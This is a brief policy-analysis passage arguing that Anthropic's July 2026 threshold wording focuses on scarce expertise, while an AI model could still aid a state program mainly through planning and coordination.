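Anthropic's July 2026 wording is close to a binding-stage rule that treats scarce expertise as the barrier, although it also requires that the team be able to complete the whole process. Expertise is the wrong stage to watch for a state whose main difficulty is organisation or materials. A model could make such a program much better at planning and coordination without replacing any world-leading specialists.
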